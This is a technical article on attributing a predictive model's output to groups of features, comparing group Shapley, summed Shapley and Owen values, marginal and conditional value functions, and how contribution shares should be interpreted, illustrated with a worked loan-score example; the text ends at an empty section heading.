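# Attributing a Model's Predictions to Groups of Features: Testing the Methods and Judging Causal Claims

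## Feature groups, contributions and shares

Feature attribution divides a predictive model's output among its inputs. When a bank's model scores a loan applicant, for example, an attribution splits the score into an amount for income, an amount for repayment history and so on. Analysts often turn these amounts into percentages. FICO, whose credit scores are the most widely used in the United States, gives a familiar example in its consumer guide *Introduction to Credit Scoring*. The guide sorts the data in a credit report into five categories with approximate weights: payment history 35%, amounts owed 30%, length of credit history 15%, and new credit and credit mix 10% each.

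Percentages like these depend on how an analyst groups the features, defines leaving a group out, and divides the credit, so two analysts can get different percentages from the same model without either making a mistake.

### Models, groups and baselines

A predictive model is a function f that takes a list of input values, the features, and returns a number. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) describes the usual set-up, in which training on known cases makes f(x) resemble a response y as closely as possible. For a lender, y might be whether the borrower repaid. An attribution divides only the model's output f(x), not the actual outcome y.

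A feature group is a set of features that the analyst treats as one unit. Each feature belongs to exactly one group. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, give the example of a house-price model with features grouped into house attributes (building year and floor area), locality (distance to the nearest shop and to public transport) and surroundings (crime rate and air pollution). Alternatively, they suggest grouping strongly dependent features together, because single-feature contributions spread a joint effect thinly over all of them. In their view there is no gold standard, and it can be informative to explain the same prediction under several groupings. The units also have no fixed scale. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) points out that a unit can be a whole image instead of a pixel, or a word instead of the text fragments that a language model processes.

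Every contribution is relative to a baseline, the reference input or average prediction against which the analyst measures it. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) list an input of all zeros, the population mean and draws from the training data among the common choices. They illustrate the effect of this choice with a model that multiplies two features, both equal to 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), each feature gets half the credit, but with a baseline of (1, 0), the second feature gets all of it because the first has not changed. Both results are correct because each explains the change from a different baseline.

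### Coalitions and the value function

To find out what a group contributes, the analyst needs to know what the model would output without it. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that 26 existing explanation methods all work by simulating the removal of features. The methods differ in how they remove features, which model behaviour they examine, and how they summarize the results.

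A coalition is a set of features or groups that the analyst treats as present while treating the rest as absent. The value function v(S) gives the model's output when only coalition S is present. Most models cannot run with missing inputs, so the value function must fill in values for the absent features. The simplest option is to use the baseline value. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) describes two other options, which average the output over values from the data. The marginal value function draws the absent features independently of the present ones, and the conditional value function draws them from their distribution given the present ones.

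A small loan-score model makes this concrete. It has three yes-or-no features, each coded 1 or 0:

f = 2a1 + a2 + 3b + 6·a1·a2·b

Group A = {a1, a2} could hold two facts about income, and group B = {b} could hold one fact about past repayment. The last term is an interaction that adds 6 points only when all three features equal 1. The applicant's features are all 1 and the baseline's are all 0, so a present feature takes the value 1 and an absent one takes 0. The three features form eight coalitions.

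| Features present | Calculation | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| a1 | 2 | 2 |
| a2 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 3 | 3 |
| a1, a2 (group A) | 2 + 1 | 3 |
| a1, b | 2 + 3 | 5 |
| a2, b | 1 + 3 | 4 |
| a1, a2, b (both groups) | 2 + 1 + 3 + 6 | 12 |

When the players are groups, the features in each group enter and leave together, so only four of the eight values matter: 0 for neither group, 3 for A alone, 3 for B alone and 12 for both. The task is to divide the 12 points between A and B.

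### The Shapley value

One way to divide the 12 points is to add the groups one at a time and credit each with the increase it brings. If A is added first, it gets 3 points and B gets 9; if B is added first, these are reversed. Both orders account for all 12 points, but each group gets three times as much credit when it is added second. Banks have the same problem when they explain why two runs of a stress-test forecast differ. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) shows that every order of changing the inputs accounts for the whole gap, but that each input's share generally depends on the order, because whichever input is changed later gets the credit for the interactions.

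The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players, removes the dependence on order by averaging over all orders. For a group i among n groups the formula is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every coalition S of groups that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of groups in S. The second bracket is the change in output when i joins S. The first is a weight, and as Sarpong and Commey explain, it equals the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random order. With three groups the weights are 1/3 for joining first, 1/6 for joining after each of the other two alone, and 1/3 for joining last. With two groups they are 1/2 and 1/2, so

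φ(A) = ½ × (3 − 0) + ½ × (12 − 3) = 1.5 + 4.5 = 6

and the same arithmetic gives φ(B) = 6.

Shapley's argument for this particular average is that no other rule has all four of the following properties.

- Efficiency: the contributions add up to the total, v(all groups) − v(no groups).
- Symmetry: two groups that add the same amount to every coalition containing neither of them get equal contributions.
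- Null player: a group that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- Linearity: if one value function is a weighted sum of others, its contributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.

Textbooks count them differently. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* has only three axioms, because its version of efficiency also covers null players.

The loan score shows why only one division satisfies all four properties. The model splits into three pieces. The piece 2a1 + a2 is worth 3 points whenever A is present. Group B adds nothing to it, so B gets 0 and, by efficiency, A gets 3. Likewise, the piece 3b gives 3 to B and 0 to A. The interaction is worth 6 when both groups are present and 0 otherwise, so the groups are interchangeable in it and, by symmetry, each gets 3. By linearity, these amounts add up to 3 + 0 + 3 = 6 for A and 0 + 3 + 3 = 6 for B. Sarpong and Commey sketch the general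 proof, which works the same way. Any value function can be split into pieces that are nonzero only when every player in a certain set is present, and the properties determine how each piece is divided.

The proof takes v as given, so it doesn't help an analyst choose between value functions. The equal split of the interaction is a convention that comes from the symmetry property, and nothing in the model determines which group earned those 6 points. A reason to treat the groups unequally is therefore also a reason to doubt the rule. Other ways to score a group, such as adding the Shapley values of its individual features, may not give 6.

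### From contributions to shares

A contribution share is a group's contribution divided by the total being explained. In the loan example, each group's share is 6/12, or 50%, which is easy to interpret. Shares are easier to misread when contributions have different signs. Suppose three groups contribute +9, −3 and +6 to a prediction 12 points above its baseline. Analysts can convert these contributions to percentages in at least three ways.

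| Contribution | Share of the total (12) | Share of the absolute sum (18) | Share after setting negatives to zero (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +9 | 75% | 50% | 60% |
| −3 | −25% | 17% | 0% |
| +6 | 50% | 33% | 40% |

The shares in the first column follow the definition and add up to 100%. But the two positive groups alone add up to 125%, so the 75% can't be read as part of a whole. This problem gets worse as the total shrinks. With contributions of +9, −3 and −5, the total is 1 and the first group's share is 900%.

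Dividing a group's absolute contribution by the sum of all groups' absolute contributions keeps every share between 0 and 100%, but it gives a group that lowered the score by 3 the same share as one that raised it by 3. Joseph (2019), in *Parametric inference with universal function approximators*, reports direction separately. Joseph's "Shapley share coefficient" is a variable's fraction of the absolute contributions, averaged over a set of cases, with a plus or minus sign taken from a corresponding linear model.

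The third method is also in current use. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), a study of synthetic survey respondents, uses Shapley values to divide a regression's predictive accuracy on held-out data among respondents' attributes. Some values are negative because a weak predictor can make held-out predictions worse. To measure how concentrated the accuracy is, the study sets negative values to zero and rescales the rest to total 100%. Its replication files include the original signed values. Risk managers also have to choose how to handle negative values. In *Sharpening Shapley Allocation* (2025), which divides a bank's risk among its portfolios, one minor portfolio has a small negative value. Setting negatives to zero gives that portfolio no share of the risk, while taking absolute values assigns it a positive amount of about the same size.

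All of these methods are valid, but a percentage is nearly useless without its denominator. It should be reported with the signed contributions, the baseline and the total. Sarpong and Commey's reporting checklist includes this item, along with the grouping and whether the figures are signed, absolute, normalized or clipped.

### One prediction or the average

The explanations so far are called local because each one explains a single prediction. A global explanation describes the model over a whole population. The two can look identical on the page, and people easily confuse them.

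A second loan applicant has a1 = 1, a2 = 0 and b = 1. The interaction disappears, the score is 5, and the group Shapley values are 2 for A and 3 for B. The shares are now 40% and 60%, although the model and baseline are the same, so these figures describe individual predictions rather than the model as a whole. FICO gives a similar warning about its five percentages, saying that the importance of any factor depends on the information in the entire credit report. For example, applying for new credit can matter more than the general 10% suggests for someone with few accounts or a short credit history.

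Averaging local contributions is also a problem because positive and negative values can cancel. If the baseline is the average prediction, each person's contributions add up to their prediction minus that average. These totals are positive for some people and negative for others, and they average to zero over the population. Averaging absolute contributions avoids the cancellation and measures how far each group moves predictions, but not whether it makes them more accurate.

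Measuring how much a feature group contributes to a model's accuracy requires a different value function. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, define v(S) as the reduction in the model's average prediction error when it uses the features in S instead of predicting the mean for everyone. They then apply the Shapley formula to this v and call the method SAGE. Each contribution is now an amount of accuracy rather than an amount of score. A group that pushes predictions a long way in the wrong direction can have large local contributions and a negative SAGE value. The claim "income accounts for 40%" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether it refers to one applicant's score, the average movement in scores or the model's accuracy.

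### Four questions to put to a share

An auditor who receives a table of shares has four things to check, and the order matters.

1. Is the computation correct?
2. Does the number match the model's behaviour?
3. Does it describe a cause of the model's output?
4. Does it describe a cause of the real outcome?

A yes to any of them does not carry over to the next.

The first question is about estimation error, the gap between an approximate contribution and the exact one for the same value function. The loan contributions of 6 and 6 are exact, so they have no such error. The second is about faithfulness, which is how accurately an attribution represents the model's behaviour, and an exact number can still mislead here. Someone who takes "A contributes 50%" to mean that removing A would halve the score expects a fall of 6 points, but the table of coalition values shows a fall of 9, from 12 to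 3. Sarpong and Commey found a similar mistake in published applied papers, which claimed that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the size of its contribution. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) adds that Shapley attributions are sensitive to correlated features and can assign misleading importance under certain model structures, even when computed correctly.

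A feature can carry information about a model's predictions, which is the subject of the second question, without influencing them, which is the subject of the third. Suppose a model uses salary and ignores job title, and the two are closely associated in the data. Under a conditional value function, job title gets a contribution because knowing the title narrows down the likely salary and therefore the likely score. Covert and colleagues note that SAGE can likewise give non-zero importance to a feature the model does not use, and that this may be desirable in some cases. Job title's contribution may accurately describe what the title reveals about the model's predictions, but changing only the job title on the form would leave the score unchanged.

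The fourth question is about the world outside the model. In the loan example, b is a cause of the output, because changing it from 1 to 0 and leaving the rest alone lowers the score from 12 to 3. It doesn't follow that b affects repayment. If a clerk deleted a missed payment from an applicant's file, the score would rise, but the applicant would have no more money than before. Sarpong and Commey also found applied papers that treat a feature's larger contribution as evidence that it matters more to the underlying phenomenon. They argue that no standard attribution method supports that reading without strong further assumptions about how the data came about, and that those assumptions belong in a separate, explicit causal model.

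## Defining the contribution of a group

In the loan-score example, groups A and B each received 6 of the 12 points. That split depends on how the features are grouped and which score measures a group's contribution. For this model, different standard scores give group A 6, 7 or 9 points.

### Ways of forming groups

Most analysts group features by meaning or by data source. Au, Herbinger and colleagues (2022) call this knowledge-driven grouping in *Grouped feature importance and combined features effect plot*. They apply it to smartphone data from 624 people, where the groups include music consumption, mobility, and communication and social activity. These groups have names that readers already understand, and they can match a practical decision, such as whether to keep paying for a data source.

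Grouping features by source also helps when the individual features mean little alone. A categorical feature such as job type usually enters a model as several yes-or-no columns, one per category, and Jullum and colleagues suggest treating those columns as one group. Grouping by source helps in the same way when hundreds of features are engineered from a few data sources.

But meaningful categories sometimes overlap. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) explains models that predict Alzheimer's disease and breast cancer stage from gene activity, and groups the genes by biological pathway. It adds up the attributions in each pathway, then rescales the totals because a gene that belongs to several pathways is counted more than once.

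An analyst can also group features by statistical dependence, using clustering. They compute a dissimilarity for every pair of features, merge the two closest, and keep merging the closest clusters until all the features form one tree. Cutting the tree at a chosen threshold gives the groups.

The groups that clustering finds depend on how dependence between features is measured. In *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021) built seven features in three independent groups. Four features were noisy functions of one another, including a square and a sine, two traced a noisy circle, and one was independent of the rest. With a measure based on mutual information, which captures non-linear dependence, clustering recovered all three groups at a threshold of 0.7. With ordinary correlation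 and the same threshold, clustering joined only two features and left the other five ungrouped.

Clustering keeps strongly dependent features together. If the resulting groups are fully independent, the marginal and conditional value functions give the same group contributions. But Au and colleagues point out that statistically similar features may not form a group that makes sense to a specialist.

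Position is often the natural basis for grouping features in images and time series, because a single pixel or time point rarely means much and its neighbours usually carry similar information. Jullum and colleagues propose cutting a time series into chunks. *ShapBPT* (2026) groups pixels with a tree of regions that adapts to the image, and *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) nests image segments inside larger ones, down to single pixels. For networks that change over time, *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (2026) groups features by the event they describe. The weakness of grouping by position is that a boundary through the middle of an object divides the object's credit between two regions.

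For an audit, it is usually best to start by grouping features by meaning, because each group's share has to be reported under a name. Clustering is then useful for checking which named groups overlap statistically.

### Dividing the score among groups

The group Shapley value treats each group as one player and gives A and B 6 points each. To compute it with *shapr* (2025), a package for R and Python, the user supplies a named list of the features in each group.

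The summed Shapley value of a group is the total of the Shapley values computed for each of its features. In the loan score, a1 gets 4 points, a2 gets 3 and b gets 5, so A now has 7 points (58%) and B has 5 (42%).

The six orders in which the three features can arrive show where the extra point comes from. Each row lists what each feature adds when it arrives.

| Order of arrival | a1 | a2 | b | Group A in total |
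|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1, a2, b | 2 | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| a2, a1, b | 2 | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| b, a1, a2 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 9 |
| b, a2, a1 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| a1, b, a2 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 9 |
| a2, b, a1 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Average of all six | 4 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Average of the first four | 3.5 | 2.5 | 6 | 6 |

Whichever feature is added last receives the 6-point interaction. Group A has two of the three features, so one of them is last in four of the six orders. When each group is added as a unit, the two orders with b between a1 and a2 cannot occur, and each group is last in half of the remaining orders.

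The average of the first four orders is the Owen value, which Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977. It uses only those orders in which the members of each group arrive one directly after another. For a feature i in a group of g features, with m groups in all, the formula is

ω(i) = Σ_T Σ_K [ |T|! · (m − |T| − 1)! / m! ] × [ |K|! · (g − |K| − 1)! / g! ] × [ v(Q ∪ K ∪ {i}) − v(Q ∪ K) ]

T runs over the sets of other groups, Q contains all the features in the groups in T, and K runs over the subsets of i's own group that exclude i. The two weights are Shapley weights, one for the order of the groups and one for the order of the features within i's group.

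The same values come from a calculation in two steps. First, let each part of group A stand in for the whole group and compute its Shapley value against B. This gives 2 for a1 alone, 1 for a2 alone and 6 for both together. Then apply the Shapley formula to those three numbers:

ω(a1) = ½ × (2 − 0) + ½ × (6 − 1) = 3.5

ω(a2) = ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (6 − 2) = 2.5

The second step divides A's 6 points among its features, so the Owen values in a group always add up to its group Shapley value. Miroshnikov and colleagues prove this in general. An analyst can therefore report 6 points for income data and then break that figure down by feature without changing the total. The method also extends to groups nested inside larger groups.

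Using Owen values means giving up the symmetry property. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) explains that two features the value function treats identically can get different Owen values if they belong to different groups. If the loan score consisted only of the interaction 6·a1·a2·b, the three features would be interchangeable, but b would get 3 points while a1 and a2 would get 1.5 each.

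### Scores based on removing a group

The simplest score for a group compares the full output with the output when only that group is left out. Leaving out A lowers this applicant's loan score by 9 points, and so does leaving out B. Each drop includes the whole interaction between A and B, so their sum, 18, counts it twice. Naudot and colleagues show that such scores need not add up to the total. They can also be too small. If two groups carry the same information and the model needs only one of them, both drops are zero.

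Permuting and refitting measure accuracy, so they need cases with known outcomes. To permute a group, the analyst shuffles its values among the cases, moving all of its features together to preserve the relationships between them. The group's score is the resulting increase in the model's error. Refitting means training a new model without the group and comparing its error with the original model's.

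To illustrate both with the loan model, suppose also that applicants fall evenly into the eight combinations of features and that the true outcome always equals the score, so the model starts with no error. Permuting A raises the mean squared error to 13.75, and permuting B raises it to 13.5. The best new model without A has an error of 6.875, and the best without B has an error of 6.75.

Here, refitting the model without the group increases the error exactly half as much as shuffling the group's values does, because the groups are independent. The original model still uses the shuffled values, which are now wrong, while the refitted model predicts the average score for each value of the remaining features.

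| Score | Group A | Group B | Sum | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group Shapley | 6 | 6 | 12 | How does the output divide among the groups as units? |
| Summed Shapley | 7 | 5 | 12 | How much do the group's features receive when each counts separately? |
| Owen | 3.5 + 2.5 | 6 | 12 | How does each group's part divide among its features? |
| Leaving one group out | 9 | 9 | 18 | How far does the output fall without this group? |
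| Permuting (squared error) | 13.75 | 13.5 | 27.25 | How much does this model's accuracy depend on the group? |
| Refitting (squared error) | 6.875 | 6.75 | 13.625 | How much accuracy would a new model lose without the group? |

Only the first three scores divide the 12 points. An analyst can still turn the others into percentages by dividing by their sum, but these are percentages of the summed drops or errors, not of the applicant's score.

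### When group and summed Shapley values agree

Jullum and colleagues prove that a group's Shapley value equals the sum of its features' Shapley values when the model is additive across groups and the groups are statistically independent. A model is additive across groups if it is a sum of terms that each use features from only one group. Under these two conditions, each group's contribution is its term minus that term's average.

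The two scores differ because they divide interactions differently. As the proof of Shapley's result showed, any value function is a sum of pieces, each nonzero only when every feature in a certain set is present. Summing the features' scores divides each piece equally among its features, while the group value divides it equally among the groups that contain those features. The loan interaction is worth 6 points and involves three features, two of them in A, so A gets 4 points by summing and 3 as a group. If all of a piece's features are in one group, that group gets the whole piece under both methods. Without the interaction, both methods would give A and B 3 points each.

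Additivity ensures that the model itself has no pieces that cross groups. Independence matters because Jullum and colleagues use a conditional value function, which can create crossing pieces even when the model has none. Suppose a1, a2 and b always have the same value, and the model uses only b. Knowing any one of the three is enough to predict the output, so each feature gets a third of the credit. Group A therefore gets two thirds when the credit for a1 and a2 is summed, but only half when A is treated as a single unit. With a marginal value function, additivity alone would make the two results equal.

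The two conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For example, if an interaction involves only two features, one in each of two groups, both methods split it equally between the groups. Au and colleagues derive the corresponding result for accuracy-based Shapley scores, where the gap between the two methods depends only on higher-order interactions between the group's features and those of other groups.

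Jullum and colleagues ran simulations with ten Gaussian features to see how far the scores diverge in practice. They sorted the features into either five pairs or three groups of four, four and two. The correlation between features was 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 or 0.9. They used a linear model and a non-linear one built from cosines, each in three versions: without interactions, with interactions inside groups, and with interactions between groups. They scaled every model's output to a standard deviation of 1, then measured the average absolute difference between the two scores over 100 test cases per setting.

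In the linear models, the difference grew with the correlation, and interactions had little effect, even between groups. The counting rule explains this, since each between-group interaction multiplies two features from different groups. The non-linear models behaved similarly when they had no interactions or only within-group ones.

For the non-linear model with interactions between groups, however, the difference was already large when the features were independent, and it didn't grow with correlation. This is puzzling, because these interactions also involve only two features at a time, so the exact scores should agree when the features are independent. The difference may come from approximating each expectation with 1,000 random draws, which Jullum and colleagues note is enough on its own to keep the measured differences above zero.

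Another experiment held the correlation inside groups at 0.87 and varied only the correlation between groups. When the correlation between groups was low, the two scores stayed close despite the strong dependence inside each group. With three groups, any increase in that correlation widened the difference between the scores, but with five pairs only a strong correlation did. An analyst deciding whether the choice of score matters should therefore check the dependence between groups first.

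Jullum and colleagues also applied group Shapley values to car insurance data with 10,302 records and 23 features in three groups: personal information, track record and car information. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, predicted the probability of a claim, and the average prediction was 27.3%. For a single mother with two children who drive and a 27-mile journey to work, personal information raised the prediction most. For a father with ten points on his driving record and a past licence suspension, track record raised it most. These explanations are plausible, but the example includes no independent check of the amounts.

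### Comparing accuracy-based scores

Au and colleagues compared permutation, refitting and Shapley importance in simulations where they knew how the outcome depended on each group. Their Shapley score divides the model's accuracy among the groups, and they computed it by permuting absent groups.

One simulation had 1,000 cases and three groups of ten features each. Group 2 was a near copy of group 1, and group 3 was independent of both. The outcome depended twice as strongly on the signal shared by groups 1 and 2 as on the signal in group 3. The model was a support vector machine, which can fit non-linear patterns. The table shows the increase in squared error or, for Shapley importance, each group's part of the accuracy.

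| Score | Group 1 | Group 2 (near copy of 1) | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permuting | 2.64 | 2.57 | 1.75 |
| Shapley importance | 4.12 | 4.01 | 1.54 |
| Refitting without the group | −0.01 | 0.00 | 1.01 |

Group 3 has about 16% of the Shapley importance but nearly all of the refitting score. Both figures are reasonable because they measure different things. The fitted model relies on both groups 1 and 2, so shuffling either one makes its predictions worse. A refitted model needs only one of them, because both supply the same information.

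Training a model on one group alone helps reveal such overlap. Groups 1 and 2 each reduced the error by 3.93 on their own, even though removing either one from the full set did not increase it. Au and colleagues also ran a procedure that added groups one at a time on 100 random splits of the data. It chose group 1 first in 46 splits and group 2 first in 54. It always added group 3 next, and it added the remaining copy in only 15 splits.

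The same pattern can occur in real data. In a task with 129 fuel samples, measurements from the ultraviolet and visible spectrum predicted heat value fairly well on their own. Refitting the model without them reduced the error, so their score was negative. But permuting them in the original model increased the error, which shows that the model was using them.

A second simulation tested whether the scores recover the true importance of groups that are independent of each other. Three groups affected the outcome equally and a fourth had no effect. When the features inside every group were about equally correlated, all the methods ranked the groups correctly. When this correlation differed between groups, every method gave less importance to groups with weaker internal correlation. With a random forest, the permutation-based scores gave the least internally correlated of the three influential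 groups less than half the importance of the most correlated one.

The model is the likely cause. Over 500 repetitions, the forest's trees more often made their first split on features from the highly correlated group, including features with no effect on the outcome. Refitting was less affected by this problem but did not avoid it entirely. The scores therefore reflect what a particular model or learning method picked up.

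Au and colleagues recommend permutation when groups are nearly uncorrelated, because it is faster, and refitting when groups are correlated. That advice suits someone deciding which data to collect. But someone auditing a model already in use needs to know what that model relies on, and refitting produces a different model.

### Splitting and merging groups

Changing the groups changes the shares, even if the model and the data stay the same. If a1 and a2 become separate groups in the loan example, their combined group Shapley value rises from 6 to 7, and B's share falls from 50% to 42%. Naudot and colleagues therefore advise against comparing scores from different groupings.

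This sensitivity can allow manipulation. In *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) study payments to the owners of training data, treating each owner's data set as a group. They show that an owner can often earn more by dividing the data among several subsidiaries, which they call a shell company attack. Their proof requires a condition on how value grows with the amount of data. For three features, the equivalent condition is a positive three-way interaction, as in the loan score. If that interaction were −6 instead of +6, splitting A would lower its total from 0 to −1.

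To prevent the attack, Lee and colleagues require that a group's value not depend on how the other features are grouped. They prove that only the summed Shapley value meets this requirement along with group versions of the four Shapley properties. Jullum and colleagues, however, see no reason to prefer the summed value, because it is not a true Shapley value for the groups and takes longer to compute.

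Summing takes the features as given, while the group Shapley value takes the groups as given. Summing therefore protects against regrouping only as long as the features stay fixed. Suppose the lender stores past repayment in two columns instead of one, and the model requires both to equal 1 wherever it previously used b. The interaction now involves four features, two in each group, so the summed values change from 7 and 5 to 6 and 6. The group Shapley values stay at 6 and 6.

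Summing the features' individual Shapley values makes sense when the features are natural units and someone with a stake in the result chooses the groups. The group Shapley value is better when the number of columns depends arbitrarily on how the data were prepared, as with categorical features.

Group size raises a similar problem. In another simulation by Au and colleagues, one group had six features, two of them relevant, and another had two features, one of them relevant. The three relevant features mattered equally. The larger group's importance was about 1.1 and the smaller group's about 0.55. Some methods divide a group's importance by its number of features, which gives 0.18 and 0.27 and reverses the ranking. That adjustment may suit someone who wants to collect as few features as possible, but it lowers the larger group's score because of its four irrelevant features.

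An analyst can limit these problems by fixing the groups before seeing any shares and using the same groups for every model being compared. Reporting the summed values next to the group values also helps, when the number of features allows it. A gap between them, such as the 1 point in the loan example, shows that part of the output depends on interactions between groups and that the grouping has affected how the credit is divided.

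## Deciding what it means for a group to be absent

In the loan example, an absent feature takes the value 0. A lender could just as reasonably use values from real applicants instead, which would change the contributions. When groups are correlated, this choice can determine whether a group that the model never uses gets a share of the prediction.

### Three value functions

Let x be the case to explain, x_S the values of its present features, and "rest" the absent features. X is a random case from the data, and E stands for an average. The three ways of filling in absent features have these formulas.

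- Single-baseline: v(S) = f(x_S, r_rest), where r is the reference input.
- Marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)], an average over the absent features of all cases.
- Conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], an average over only the cases that match x_S.

Many papers call the marginal version "interventional" and the conditional version "observational". Other value functions depend on how real variables would respond if someone changed those treated as present, so computing them requires a causal graph.

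The single-baseline version needs one run of the model per coalition. For the marginal version, the analyst takes a background sample of K cases, overwrites their present features with the values in x, and averages the model's outputs:

v(S) ≈ (1/K) × Σ_k f(x_S, z_rest(k))

Here z(k) is the k-th background case. Each background case supplies the values of all the absent features together, so these features keep their relationships with one another. The calculation breaks only the relationships between present and absent features.

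Even without correlation, moving from a single baseline to a background sample can change the shares. Suppose again that loan applicants fall evenly into the eight combinations of a1, a2 and b. The average score is 3.75. With only group A present, b equals 1 for half of the background applicants, so v(A) = 2 + 1 + 1.5 + 3 = 7.5. With only group B present, v(B) = 1 + 0.5 + 3 + 1.5 = 6. Then

φ(A) = ½ × (7.5 − 3.75) + ½ × (12 − 6) = 4.875

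φ(B) = ½ × (6 − 3.75) + ½ × (12 − 7.5) = 3.375

The shares are now 59% and 41% instead of 50% each. The extra credit for A comes from the interaction, because A's part of the condition is rarer. Only a quarter of applicants have both a1 and a2 equal to 1, while half have b equal to 1.

The conditional version is harder to estimate. Averaging over cases that match x_S exactly works for a few yes-or-no features, but exact matches soon become too rare as the number of features or their possible values grows. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, sort the alternatives into two families. One family, Monte Carlo methods, draws the absent features from an estimate of their conditional distribution. That estimate can come from training cases that resemble x, an assumed form such as the multivariate normal, or a generative model.

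Regression methods train a second model to predict f(x) from the present features alone. The best prediction under squared error is the conditional average of f(x) given those features, so these methods don't need to model the distribution of the absent features. An analyst can train one such model per coalition, or a single model that also receives markers showing which features are present.

### A group the model never uses

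Suppose the model is f = x1. The data also contain x2, which the model ignores. Both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Each feature is its own group, and both equal 2 in the case we want to explain. The model predicts 2 for this case and 0 on average, so the difference to divide between the two groups is 2.

| Groups present | Marginal v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
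|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| group 1 (x1 = 2) | 2 | 2 |
| group 2 (x2 = 2) | 0 | 1.6 |
| both | 2 | 2 |

The two columns differ only where x2 is present and x1 is absent. The marginal value function draws x1 from its overall distribution, whose average is 0. The conditional value function uses the average of x1 among cases with x2 = 2. For standard normal features, that average is the correlation times the value of x2, or 0.8 × 2 = 1.6.

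The marginal contributions are

φ(1) = ½ × (2 − 0) + ½ × (2 − 0) = 2

φ(2) = ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (2 − 2) = 0

and the conditional contributions are

φ(1) = ½ × (2 − 0) + ½ × (2 − 1.6) = 1.2

φ(2) = ½ × (1.6 − 0) + ½ × (2 − 2) = 0.8

Group 2 therefore gets either nothing or 40% of the same prediction, and both calculations are correct. The 40% result does not violate the null-player property. Rozenfeld (2024) points out in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* that the Shapley properties concern the value function v, not the model f. Here x2 changes v from 0 to 1.6.

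Rozenfeld also derives a general formula for linear models with two features like these. For f = x1 and correlation ρ, the formula assigns ρ·x2/2 to x2 and the remainder to x1. The credit for the unused group thus depends on that group's own value. If x2 were −2 instead of 2, the contributions of x1 and x2 would be 2.8 and −0.8, or 140% and −40% of the prediction, which would still be 2.

The effect also appears in global explanations. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, simulated the model f = 2x1 + x3, where an unused x2 again had a correlation of 0.8 with x1. The importance scores divided up the predictions' variance of 5. The exact score for x2 was 1.28 under the conditional value function, about 26% of the total, and 0 under the marginal one. The conditional estimate for x2 differed significantly from zero in all 60 simulated samples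 of 500 cases, while the marginal estimate did so in 5% of them, about the rate expected by chance.

### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither value function is right in general. Marginal values describe the trained model, while conditional values describe the predictive relationships in the data, regardless of which features the model uses.

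The case for marginal values is strongest when someone affected by a particular model is owed an explanation. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must notify the applicant, and Miroshnikov and colleagues note that this means explaining which attributes in the model contributed to the refusal. A conditional explanation could lead the applicant to correct an attribute that the model doesn't use.

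Chen and colleagues tested this use on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They trained a logistic regression to predict default and ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value. They then replaced as many as ten features with their averages, one at a time, and recorded how far the predicted log odds of default fell. The log odds fell much more when they followed the marginal ranking.

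The experiment illustrates what marginal values measure, but its result was almost guaranteed by the arithmetic. In a linear model, a feature's marginal contribution is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly how far the output moves when you set the feature to its average.

The case for conditional values is strongest in research that uses the model only to study the data. Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that if the outcome equals f(X) plus noise independent of the features, the conditional contributions for the model are the same as those for the outcome itself, so they don't depend on the model's form.

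To test this use, Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, chose 40 at random, and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one of several correlated features and drop the others. Ranking the genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 at each position in the list than ranking by marginal values.

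But with an elastic net, which spreads weight over correlated features, marginal values performed about as well as conditional values had with the lasso. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours. A researcher can therefore sometimes account for correlation when choosing the model and keep the simpler value function.

An auditor may also want conditional values. If a lender leaves a sensitive attribute out of its model, the attribute's marginal contribution is zero by definition, but its conditional contribution can show that predictions still vary with the attribute through correlated features. Chen and colleagues suggest this use, though they add that simpler methods, such as correlation analysis, can also find these features.

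Rozenfeld disagrees with choosing by purpose and rejects conditional values for correlated features altogether, on causal grounds. Gnasso holds that the two value functions measure different things, which fits the worked example better, since 0% is right for what the model uses and 40% is right for how the Shapley formula divides the predictive information. A report that gives only one of these numbers can mislead a reader who is looking for the other. According to Gnasso, recent releases of TreeSHAP, a popular program for explaining tree-based models, use the marginal version by default, so an analyst may be using it without having chosen it.

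### Unrealistic inputs

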